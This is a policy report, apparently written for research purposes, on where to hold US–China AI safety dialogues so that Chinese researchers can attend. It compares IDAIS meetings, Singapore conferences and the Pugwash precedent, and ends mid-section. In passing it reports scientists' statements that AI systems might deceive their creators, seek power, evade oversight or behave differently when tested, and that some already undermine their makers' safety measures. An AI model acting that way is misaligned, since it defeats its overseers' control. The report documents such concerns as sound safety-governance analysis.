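# Choosing venues for international AI safety dialogues so that Chinese researchers can attend

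## Why Chinese participation matters and what organisers are advised to look for in a venue

At a safety dialogue, people from several countries discuss the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. Scientists and research organisations have held a growing number of these meetings in the 2020s, many of them to bring researchers from China together with researchers from the United States and its allies. The location strongly affects who can attend, because the host country may refuse a Chinese researcher a visa or grant it after the meeting has finished. Some Chinese specialists also need permission from their own authorities to travel abroad.

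Most such meetings are a form of track II diplomacy. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) adopt an older definition of this as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", intended to help resolve a conflict. Participants may have close contacts in government but speak in a personal capacity. Track 1.5 meetings also include officials, who take part unofficially alongside the outside experts. The difference probably matters for travel. Guest and colleagues point out that governments already have systems to support summits. A computer scientist travelling to a track II meeting usually has a letter from the organiser and waits for a visa like other applicants.

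Nobody seems to keep an official list of these meetings. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 track II dialogues between China and the West. Kimmel gives no date for the count and does not make clear whether it covers only the previous two years. The number may come from the new edition of Concordia AI's yearly survey, which its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced in July 2026. The increase in dialogues is clearer than the exact count, as Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) also found in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of track II dialogues had risen since 2023.

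### The case for inviting Chinese researchers

China is one of the two countries that lead in building powerful AI systems, so safety advice that only Americans and Europeans have discussed leaves out a large share of the people who would have to follow it. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the Chinese government's spending on AI research at the same order of magnitude as the American government's. The guide also argues that lower risk from advanced AI benefits every country, while a developer that slows down to be careful bears the burden alone. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the caution to others, and competition can weaken safety standards everywhere. This is a good argument for some kind of coordination, but it does not by itself show that scientists need to meet in person.

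The stronger reason to hold meetings is that there would be so little contact without them. Guest and colleagues think relations between the US and China are too strained for cooperation on safety to emerge by default, and the record of official contact supports their view. When governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, they left China out, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments did hold talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By MacCarthy and Schonander's account, Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue, but four months later Kimmel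 still found few details about it.

Unofficial organisers can also learn from the Geneva meeting, which went wrong even though it had Chinese participants. If an organiser replaces a machine-learning scientist who cannot get a visa with a policy scholar who can, the attendance list looks just as international, but the technical discussion loses someone it needed.

Participants in a dialogue sometimes also agree on a consensus statement, which they sign at the meeting or afterwards. Guest and colleagues consider such a statement particularly useful when both American and Chinese participants sign it. Each side may hold back from safety measures because it expects the other to ignore them. A joint statement makes it public that experts in both countries are worried, and that each group knows the other is. A statement signed only by Western scientists could not do this, however many of them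 signed. Publishing signatures can conflict, however, with Guest and colleagues' advice that organisers consider keeping some participants' names private.

### Objections

AI safety research overlaps with research on making AI more capable, so a frank discussion of safety can reveal ways to advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues list three possible harms: employers may forbid their staff to attend, frontier progress may speed up and leave less time for precautions, and more groups may learn to build dangerous systems, which makes coordination harder. They still rate the risk as small. Researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too, especially with scientists from a rival country present.

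That reply seems right for deliberate sharing but weaker for talk over dinner. Guest and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be willing to discuss work they have not yet got round to publishing. A later IAPS brief, *Topics for Track IIs*, tries to solve the problem through the choice of agenda. It distinguishes the spread of know-how from the risk that one side learns how advanced the other's systems are, then lists subjects that should cause neither, enough to fill a three-day meeting. They include company safety frameworks, "red lines" that no developer should cross, methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally, and tests for whether a system could evade human oversight.

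Attending can also harm participants. Some observers will see talking to Chinese scientists as dealing with an adversary, and officials may suspect private citizens of running their own foreign policy. Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers invite people from third countries, make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and cite the many earlier cases of rivals talking to reduce a shared danger. These measures help with public opinion but do less to protect security clearances. According to 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, a US specialist on China and AI policy, thinks that long stays in China or continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make an American clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has also heard that even a visit might rule a person out of some Western government jobs. A dialogue in Beijing may therefore be riskier than one in a third country for Western researchers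 who want a clearance or a government job.

Another complaint is that the two delegations differ. The Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies than the American state does, and Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average, which may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. The two sides may also use the same terms differently. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, and Kimmel warns that "secure and controllable" AI can refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners.

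Guest and colleagues answer with a precedent, the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms from 1957. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the leading British and American organisers, Joseph Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, as political outsiders at home, while their Soviet colleagues on the steering committee had direct links to the Kremlin. The committee still worked, and some of its members became friends. One could even count the Soviet connections as an advantage, since the conferences were meant to get ideas to governments.

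The hardest doubt to dispel is whether unofficial talks get ideas to governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to evaluate them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, adds that Chinese regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive content, so proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far with them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The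 track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. This is weak evidence, since there were only thirteen respondents, drawn largely from one person's contacts, but it is not surprising that people who have spent years negotiating agreements with Beijing were less optimistic.

An analysis from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that experts have already used the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, a series of meetings of senior scientists) and other track II talks to work through many of the technical questions. It says the main remaining obstacle is political. One can read that as praise for the talks or as an admission that they were not enough.

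The history of Pugwash supports both readings. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in “Communist Conclaves”*, describes how the engineer Jerome Wiesner returned from the second conference in 1958 and immediately told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a nuclear test ban would not endanger the United States. Two years later Eisenhower's own science adviser told Rabinowitch that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". The Pugwash scientists helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests during Kennedy's presidency, but the government cut its connections with them under Johnson. On this evidence, unofficial talks can give worked-out ideas to a government that wants them but have little effect on one that does not. They also depend on particular people taking the ideas home, which researchers cannot do if visa problems keep them from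 attending.

### The 2023 advice on choosing a place

Guest and colleagues found little written about safety dialogues themselves, so they based their advice on three kinds of evidence and acknowledged the weakness of each. One kind was past events that resembled a safety dialogue. Through a literature search they call non-systematic, they chose three: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference, and a series of workshops on AI ethics. At Asilomar, scientists drew up precautions for recombinant DNA research. The conference influenced regulators, but most participants came from the United States and allied countries, so it provides little evidence about talks between rivals. The workshops, which began in 2019, included participants from Eastern and Western countries but did not centre on catastrophic risks.

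They also drew on handbooks by experienced track II practitioners, chiefly Peter Jones's *Track II Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). The processes in these handbooks mostly concern violent conflict, often between groups within one country, and so differ considerably from a machine learning seminar. For the rest, they relied on their own knowledge of AI governance, though they admitted to limited experience of safety dialogues. Their advice is informed, but nobody has tested it by comparing meetings in different places.

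The passage on location takes up about half a page. It adopts four criteria from Jones:

- Social opportunities: the place should allow shared meals and excursions, so that participants get to know one another informally.
- Accessibility: participants should be able to reach it easily, which covers air connections and visa requirements as well as distance.
- Comfort: participants should be rested and in a good mood, and should feel that the organisers appreciate their coming.
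- Neutral ground: neither side should appear to have more symbolic control over the place. People may then be more willing or able to come, and may speak more freely once there.

The report names Singapore and Switzerland as examples of neutral ground because each has fairly good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore has since hosted conferences on AI safety.

Guest and colleagues do not rank the four criteria or discuss what to do when they conflict, as they easily can. Both sides may see a country as neutral, but its consulates and border officers can still make access difficult. For example, a government on good terms with Beijing can take two months to decide on a Chinese professor's visa. The report bases its case for Singapore and Switzerland only on diplomatic relations and does not examine either country's visa practice.

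A meeting in China creates the opposite conflict. Researchers who live there can attend easily because they need no foreign visa or permission to go abroad. But the venue is not neutral, foreigners have to get visas instead, and some of them will worry about their security clearances. Access therefore depends on which passports the invitees hold and where they work, as well as on the city.

The other recommendations involve smaller trade-offs. A secluded country house is good for long walks and conversation but usually hard to reach from an international airport. Informal time builds trust, but it is also when someone may say too much about unpublished work. Including third countries should make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China, yet Guest and colleagues note that among the ten countries with the largest output of AI research, India was the only one apart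 from those two that was not a clear US ally. Even in a neutral city, Chinese scientists can still be heavily outnumbered by participants from the United States and its allies.

Comfort and scenery are the obvious things to compromise on, because a tired participant still contributes more than an absent one. This suggests an order of work, though the report does not spell it out. Organisers would first find out where the specific people on their list can go, then rule out places that either side would find objectionable, and only then compare hotels.

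The half page of advice carries some extra weight because one of its authors, Fynn Heide, went on to lead the organisation that runs the IDAIS meetings. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists him in its profile *Fynn Heide* as executive director of the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI's announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) describes the Forum as running the meetings, first as a FAR.AI project from 2023 and later as an independent non-profit. It is reasonable to infer that the organisers had Jones's criteria in mind when they chose venues, though Heide's co-authorship does not show why they chose any particular one.

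### Pugwash as a precedent

Guest and colleagues treat Pugwash as the closest of their historical cases, and it is also the best documented. The first conference brought 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, to the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia in July 1957. Later conferences usually lasted three to five days. Kraft and Sachse describe how the organisers carefully chose good hotels, set aside small private rooms for impromptu talks, and planned a busy programme of banquets, picnics, concerts and walks on the beach. Two of Jones's four criteria, comfort and social opportunities, were therefore standard practice at Pugwash half a century before he published his handbook.

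Access was harder to arrange, above all in the United States. Time's *McCarran Curtain*, an early Cold War report on an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained why it was safer for consuls to delay or refuse visas. A consul who let in a visitor might endanger their own career if someone then publicly denounced the visitor for a fleeting contact with Communism decades earlier. Even scientists who would probably have got a visa disliked taking the chance. The *Bulletin*'s contributors thought it almost impossible to hold an international scientific conference in the country.

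Rubinson reports that in 1958 US officials delayed a visa for the French scientist Michel Magat, who had been invited to speak at a radiation conference in Burlington, Vermont, until it was too late for him to travel. Magat suspected that the delay was due to an earlier refusal, in 1952, over what he called his "pacifist activities". He wrote to ask Rabinowitch whether it would be "proper" to organise international conferences in the United States at all if specialists like him might be unable to attend. Pugwash first met there in 1961 and did not meet there again until 1970. Rubinson does not link these dates to Magat's letter.

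Guest and colleagues cite this page of Rubinson's chapter for the statement that visa problems sometimes kept potential participants away from Pugwash. The Magat story doesn't fully support that, because the meeting he missed was not a Pugwash conference. Better support comes from a later remark, in which Rubinson refers to Alison Kraft's research on East German scientists and their difficulties in attending Pugwash meetings in NATO countries. Magat came from France, an American ally, and if he guessed correctly, his political record held him up. An organiser who checks only how a host country treats Chinese citizens in general could miss similar trouble, since an individual's history or employer may count for more than nationality.

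The Pugwash conferences' funding hurt their credibility more than their location did, although the two were hard to separate at first. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who openly favoured better relations with Moscow, paid for the first meeting, held in the village that gave the organisation its name. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes a letter that Rabinowitch and two American colleagues published in the *Bulletin* in autumn 1960 to distance the conferences somewhat from Eaton. It acknowledged that he had funded three conferences in Canada and much of a fourth in Austria. The letter did not silence critics. Senator Thomas Dodd issued a report that called the meetings "communist conclaves" and the American participants dupes, while some on the European left suspected that the US government controlled the meetings. Guest and colleagues conclude that organisers should seek funders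 whom neither side regards as partisan. The same presumably applies to whoever owns or pays for the venue.

The Pugwash conferences are an awkward precedent for choosing neutral ground. Their organisers met in neutral Austria in 1958, but over the years they also held conferences in the East, the West and non-aligned countries. The 1960 meeting in Moscow may have done the most to change official attitudes. Kraft and Sachse call it highly significant in persuading governments, especially in Washington and London, that the conferences were relevant to their interests. It also fed suspicion. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* complained that the American press was presenting the conference as a manoeuvre by the Soviet government. Taking turns as hosts is thus an alternative to finding a neutral venue, and may impress governments more. However, it only balances out over a series of meetings, and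 each meeting excludes anyone who cannot enter the host country.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to China. Chinese scientists had relatively little involvement with Pugwash. Guest and colleagues suggest that the Cold War Soviet Union is a better guide to China's present relationship with the United States than Cold War China is.

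## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, from Oxfordshire to London

Like the Pugwash organisers, the people who run IDAIS have moved their meetings between rival sides. The first was in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Having Chinese conveners from the start may have helped attendance as much as any choice of city.

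Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum after working on the Ditchley meeting. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the Forum's independence to the second half of 2024, around the time of the Venice meeting. Another FAR.AI page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, says the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. That avoids one version of the trouble Pugwash had with Cyrus Eaton, but it doesn't identify who does fund the Forum.

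The organisers' accounts give dates, partners and statements, but hardly ever a reason for the place. Most explanations of their choices are therefore inferences.

### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang founded, more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The organisers' press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists three partners: Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The organisers held the release back until 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the dialogue at Bletchley Park too,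 presumably a mix-up of the two events.

The signatories asked governments to make developers register models above a certain capability and submit to independent audits. They also wanted any system that crossed certain "red lines" to be shut down immediately, and they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The release gives a clearer reason for the timing than for the venue. Participants hoped to inform talks between governments, and a meeting in England two weeks before the summit suited that purpose. A country house also fits two of the 2023 criteria, comfort and social opportunities, but it fits neutrality less well. Britain is a close American ally, and the Ditchley Foundation describes its work as the renewal of "democratic societies, states and alliances". That description may not seem welcoming to scientists from Beijing, but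 four people from mainland institutions signed.

The group held its second dialogue on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not name a local partner for this meeting, but three of the signatories held or had held top posts at the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, so BAAI was probably closely involved.

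The topic was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the statement turned the general idea of red lines into a list. Under it, developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The line on hacking, quoted by the news site Silicon UK, covers autonomous cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, reported "remarkable agreement" about these limits. However, the organisers had chosen the participants and probably hadn't invited people who dismissed the subject.

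On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, who probably would not have gathered in Oxfordshire. Access to them is the most plausible reason for choosing Beijing, though the organisers do not cite it. Most of the Chinese signatories also worked in the city.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue took place from 5 to 8 September 2024 at the Berggruen Institute's Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The institute, an American think tank, was the meeting's partner. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* says the meeting was about enforcing the Beijing red lines. Sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems.

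IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to agree on emergency preparedness, adopt a framework under which developers give assurance that their systems are safe, and support independent research on verification. Policymakers and other experts, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day to discuss the proposals. Nobody seems to have published a reason for choosing Venice, but the partner had a suitable building there, which may be why. Italy belongs to NATO, so unlike Switzerland it is not neutral.

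The next dialogue took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. Its local partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Participants discussed AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. In their statement, they warned that some systems already show the ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

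The World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in Shanghai on 26 July, the day after the dialogue there finished. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) explains that the conference has become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because so many experts attend it. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield all signed the dialogue's statement and appeared on the conference's main-forum programme. A foreign scientist who might not travel to China for a closed meeting of thirty people has more reason to go when the same visa and flight also cover a large conference. The organisers did not say they chose the dates for this reason, but the timing makes it a fairly safe guess.

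The group returned to England for its fifth dialogue, held in London at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language report *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) dates the dialogue to 17–19 April 2026 and prints the full statement. The Safe AI Forum co-hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford programme.

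The dialogue had a narrower subject than before, attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. The signatories expected non-state groups with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked governments and developers to agree on legal thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that Heide had taken a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua a month earlier to discuss AI safety. The organisers were therefore still visiting China in a year when the dialogue was in Europe.

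In nearly every case, the host was a participant's institution. Yao runs one of the Shanghai partners. Berggruen's president signed the Venice statement. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin programme, had signed the three previous statements before his programme co-hosted London. An organiser who chooses a venue this way finds a willing partner first and accepts the partner's city, rather than choosing a country for its diplomatic relations and then looking for a building.

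### Who signed

IDAIS lists the signatories of the first four statements with their affiliations. The table omits the London dialogue because the two Tsinghua reports name only a few of its participants.

| Meeting | Signatories | At mainland Chinese institutions | Elsewhere | Mainland share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 15 | 21% |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 54% |
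| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 20 | 35% |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 47% |

The mainland counts include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister for whom the lists give no affiliation. They exclude people with Chinese names who work elsewhere, such as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. The lists do not give nationalities, so the table cannot show how many signatories would have needed a visa.

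The venue may have mattered less than the Chinese share of signatures suggests. Chinese institutions supplied half of the signatures at the two meetings in China and 30% at the two in Europe. But most of the fall in the Chinese share between Beijing and Venice came from a rise in signatories from elsewhere, from 11 to 20, while the number from mainland China barely changed, from 13 to 11. Part of that rise came from the organisers' own staff, as five people from the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI signed in Venice, compared with two in Beijing.

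Ditchley Park was the only meeting with very few Chinese attendees, but location was not all that distinguished it from the later meetings. It was the first in the series, so Chinese scientists who were invited had little way of knowing what to expect. The organisers may also have invited fewer people from China.

The seniority of the top mainland signatories hardly varied by venue. Yao signed all four statements. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance, signed in Venice and in both Chinese cities. Less senior researchers also signed in Venice, where four of the eleven mainland signatories were assistant professors or research scientists.

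The difference between venues is clearer among company executives. Four signed in Beijing: the heads of the AI firms Zhipu and RealAI, ByteDance's head of research and the chairman of the software group AsiaInfo. None of them signed in Venice, where Zhipu's chief scientist was the only mainland signatory with a company post. No serving company executive from the mainland had signed at Ditchley Park. Two signed in Shanghai, from RealAI and the start-up Stepfun. Perhaps chief executives will spare an afternoon in Beijing but not most of a week in Italy. If so, holding the dialogues in China would do more to reach industry than to reach professors.

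The local partner seems to matter too. Three BAAI leaders signed in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai, where staff of the two Shanghai partners signed instead. HongJiang Zhang of BAAI and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed all three earlier statements, including the two in Europe, but neither signed in Shanghai. Neither man needed a foreign visa to get there, so border restrictions probably don't explain why their names are missing.

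The evidence so far is signatures, which do not prove that the signatories attended in person. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is on the Beijing list, and the organisers' account includes him among those who worked on the problem "during the event". But Concordia AI thinks his trip to Shanghai sixteen months later was his first to China. If so, he took part in the Beijing meeting remotely or only signed the text.

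The lists of signatories also omit some people who attended. Only some of those at Ditchley Park signed. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the dialogue his laboratory helped to host, but he is not listed as a signatory. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists Ya-Qin Zhang among the attendees in Venice. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory of the Venice statement, but FAR.AI's page does. To judge whether a venue made it possible for people to attend, an organiser would need attendance records and a list of refused or declined invitations, which the Safe AI Forum has not published with its statements.

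Even with those records, five small meetings could not show that the venue affected Chinese attendance. The organisers chose each guest list, and the topic, the partner and the fame of the series changed along with the city. The pattern is equally consistent with a modest venue effect and with no effect after the first meeting.

### What alternating between China and Europe does

The five dialogues alternated between Europe and China, in the order England, China, Italy, China, England, though the organisers' accounts do not present this as a rule. A researcher in Beijing who went to all five would have left the country three times, compared with five if the series had stayed in Geneva or Singapore. Alternation also lets Chinese scientists who cannot travel abroad attend some of the meetings, while a fixed neutral site would exclude them from all of them.

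Europeans have the reverse pattern, with two trips to China that may cause them trouble in later security checks. North Americans have to travel to every meeting, because the dialogue has never met on their continent. Europe serves as the Western host, so the two leading AI powers don't exchange visits and nobody from China has to apply for an American visa. Avoiding American visas may be deliberate, given how American consulates treated foreign scientists during the Cold War.

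Hosting Hinton and Bengio also lets a Chinese institute appear as an equal partner in AI safety rather than a guest at a Western project, and its leaders can invite officials to see the event. Neither side gains these advantages at a fixed neutral site.

Moving the dialogues from city to city can make it harder for the same people to keep coming, which matters because later meetings build on earlier ones. The Beijing red lines became the agenda for Venice, and the Shanghai group returned to the problem of verifying them. Only six people signed all four of the listed statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Hadfield, Heide and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Travel is one possible reason for the turnover, but organisers may also have wanted new participants or different expertise for each topic.

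The published statements do not show that the group softened its demands when it met in China, under the authorities' scrutiny. The Beijing list of prohibitions is more specific than the Ditchley one, and the Shanghai signatories made the bluntest claim about existing systems. No transcript of the sessions is public, so it is unclear how freely participants felt able to speak.

### Effects on policy

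Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that talks between scientists can make AI safety less political and build a shared understanding of the science. The dialogues have plausibly built that understanding among their own members, but there is much less evidence that they have influenced governments.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, makes the most direct claim, citing the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of unofficial texts that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The sentence does not identify a negotiation, and a text can inform delegates without changing what they agree to.

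Access to officials is better documented, and here the Chinese venues do look stronger. The organisers say that the scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". For Venice, their account names only one policymaker, a former Irish president who left office in 1997. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton also met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the 24-member Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology. But he was also in Shanghai for the World AI Conference, so these meetings cannot be attributed to the dialogue alone. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which safety risks were discussed.

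The Global AI Governance Action Plan that China released at the conference included proposals for shared safety testing and emergency response, which overlap with what the scientists wanted. That week's dialogue probably did not shape the plan, since it ended only the day before the conference opened and a thirteen-point international plan was surely in draft long before then. Earlier IDAIS statements could have influenced the drafters, but nobody has traced such a link.

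The dialogues may also have a slower influence through the signatories' own jobs. Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and helps set standards. It also promotes voluntary safety commitments, which 22 Chinese companies had signed by July 2025. People in such posts can put a dialogue's ideas into practice without waiting for a treaty. But the first version of the commitments dates from December 2024, seven months before either Wei or Hu signed an IDAIS statement.

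## Meetings in third countries: Singapore's conferences and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore as neutral ground in 2023, and the Singaporean government has since hosted two large conferences on AI safety research. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and CISS at Tsinghua also use third countries, but for talks on AI and national security that bring together a small closed group about twice a year. Chinese participants have had to go abroad for almost all of these meetings.

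### Singapore in April 2025

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) first met in December 2023. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, dealt with safety research and was subtitled International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised it. SCAI promised 50 guests in its advance announcement, *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety* (2025). More than 100 people from 11 countries came, according to the document they produced, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

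It probably helped that so many AI researchers were in Singapore that week anyway. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, said the city was hosting some 8,500 participants in the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. She said it therefore "made sense" to organise a week of AI research events around it.

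A researcher with a paper at ICLR already has a flight, a hotel and any visa they need, often paid for by an employer, so staying another day adds little expense. The organiser can invite people late, and guests can describe the trip to a cautious employer as a visit to a scientific conference, which may be easier to approve than a closed meeting with foreigners about dangerous AI. But ICLR attracts far fewer policy scholars and security specialists than machine-learning researchers. FAR.AI held a *Singapore Alignment Workshop (2025)* in the same week. Eight of its speakers, including Bengio and OpenAI's Adam Kalai, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so one trip could cover three events.

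Most Chinese guests didn't need a visa. Under a mutual exemption that took effect on 9 February 2024, holders of ordinary Chinese passports can enter Singapore without one for up to 30 days. This removes the entry barrier that is hardest to plan around, a visa decision that comes too late for the event. It doesn't help anyone whose employer or government refuses to let them go. Teo didn't mention visas in the speech, so it is only an inference that the exemption influenced the planning.

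The 2025 Consensus names 113 people. Thirteen contributors worked at mainland Chinese institutions, eight of them at Tsinghua, and two more came from Concordia AI. The list includes staff from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Scale AI, but no one from a Chinese AI company.

A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, wrote a first draft before the meeting. They based it on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and on about a dozen existing research agendas. They sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep the points on which most people agreed. Someone who missed the meeting could in principle still have influenced the text. Contributors committed themselves to less than the IDAIS signatories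 did, since the document synthesises "broad consensus" and makes no requests of governments in their name.

### The second meeting, in May 2026

The next exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) lists the venue as a hotel on Sentosa, a resort island just off Singapore's main island, and includes 17 May in the event's dates. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended. The updated text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July.

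The 2025 edition sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, and puts more emphasis on models that anyone can download and on systems that behave differently when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

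Chinese organisations had a larger part in running the second exchange. Yao, Zhou Bowen and Concordia AI's Brian Tse joined Xue and Zhang on the steering committee, which had grown to 14 members. Tse's colleague Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers.

| People named in the Singapore Consensus | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors, committees and staff | 113 | 120 |
| At mainland Chinese institutions | 13 | 18 |
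| – Tsinghua University | 8 | 3 |
| – Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2 | 5 |
| – Companies | 0 | 5 |
| – Other institutes and universities | 3 | 5 |

The table's mainland figures exclude Concordia AI, whose four people would bring the 2026 total from 18 to 22. Even 18 is more than the number of mainland signatories at any of the four IDAIS meetings with published lists, including the two in China. But the mainland share is only 15%, lower than at any of those meetings. Singapore has therefore attracted a fair number of Chinese researchers, though people from elsewhere greatly outnumber them at the conference.

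The whole increase came from companies. Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei, ByteDance and RealAI each supplied one contributor, while the number from universities and institutes stayed at 13. People from RealAI had previously signed IDAIS statements only at the meetings in China. No one contributed from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Baidu or Zhipu, which include several of the developers whose models matter most for safety.

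The list doesn't show whether travel restrictions caused these gaps. A company may not have received an invitation, may have declined one, or may have sent someone who preferred not to be named. The American company xAI is also missing from the 2026 list, presumably for reasons other than exit restrictions.

The five company names also don't prove that anyone flew in from China, because the list gives people's employers but not where they work, and Chinese technology firms have offices in Singapore. Fortune's *Can Singapore become Asia's neutral AI hub* reports that Tencent has deepened its investment there, and quotes an executive whose AI clients from China, Korea and Japan all use the city as a hub. Local offices may help organisers, because a firm that can't or won't send someone from Hangzhou might send someone from Singapore.

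The lists aren't attendance records either. They include participants who contributed to the text and committee members who could have worked remotely. In 2025 the gap between those listed and those who attended was probably small, since the official participant list from SCAI (2025) has 111 entries and the Consensus lists 113 people.

The fall in Tsinghua contributors, from eight to three, fits the idea that ICLR had helped bring academics to Singapore. ICLR was not held there in 2026. The nearest large event was ATxSummit, which AI Spectrum India (2026) describes as a gathering of policymakers and technology leaders, with speakers from OpenAI, Amazon and Nvidia. Such an event gives company staff a reason to travel, but gives less reason to a Tsinghua researcher with a paper to present. However, the organisers had also moved the agenda towards AI agents and industry practice, and would have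 wanted more company people regardless of venue or date.

### What Singapore gains, and whether it is neutral

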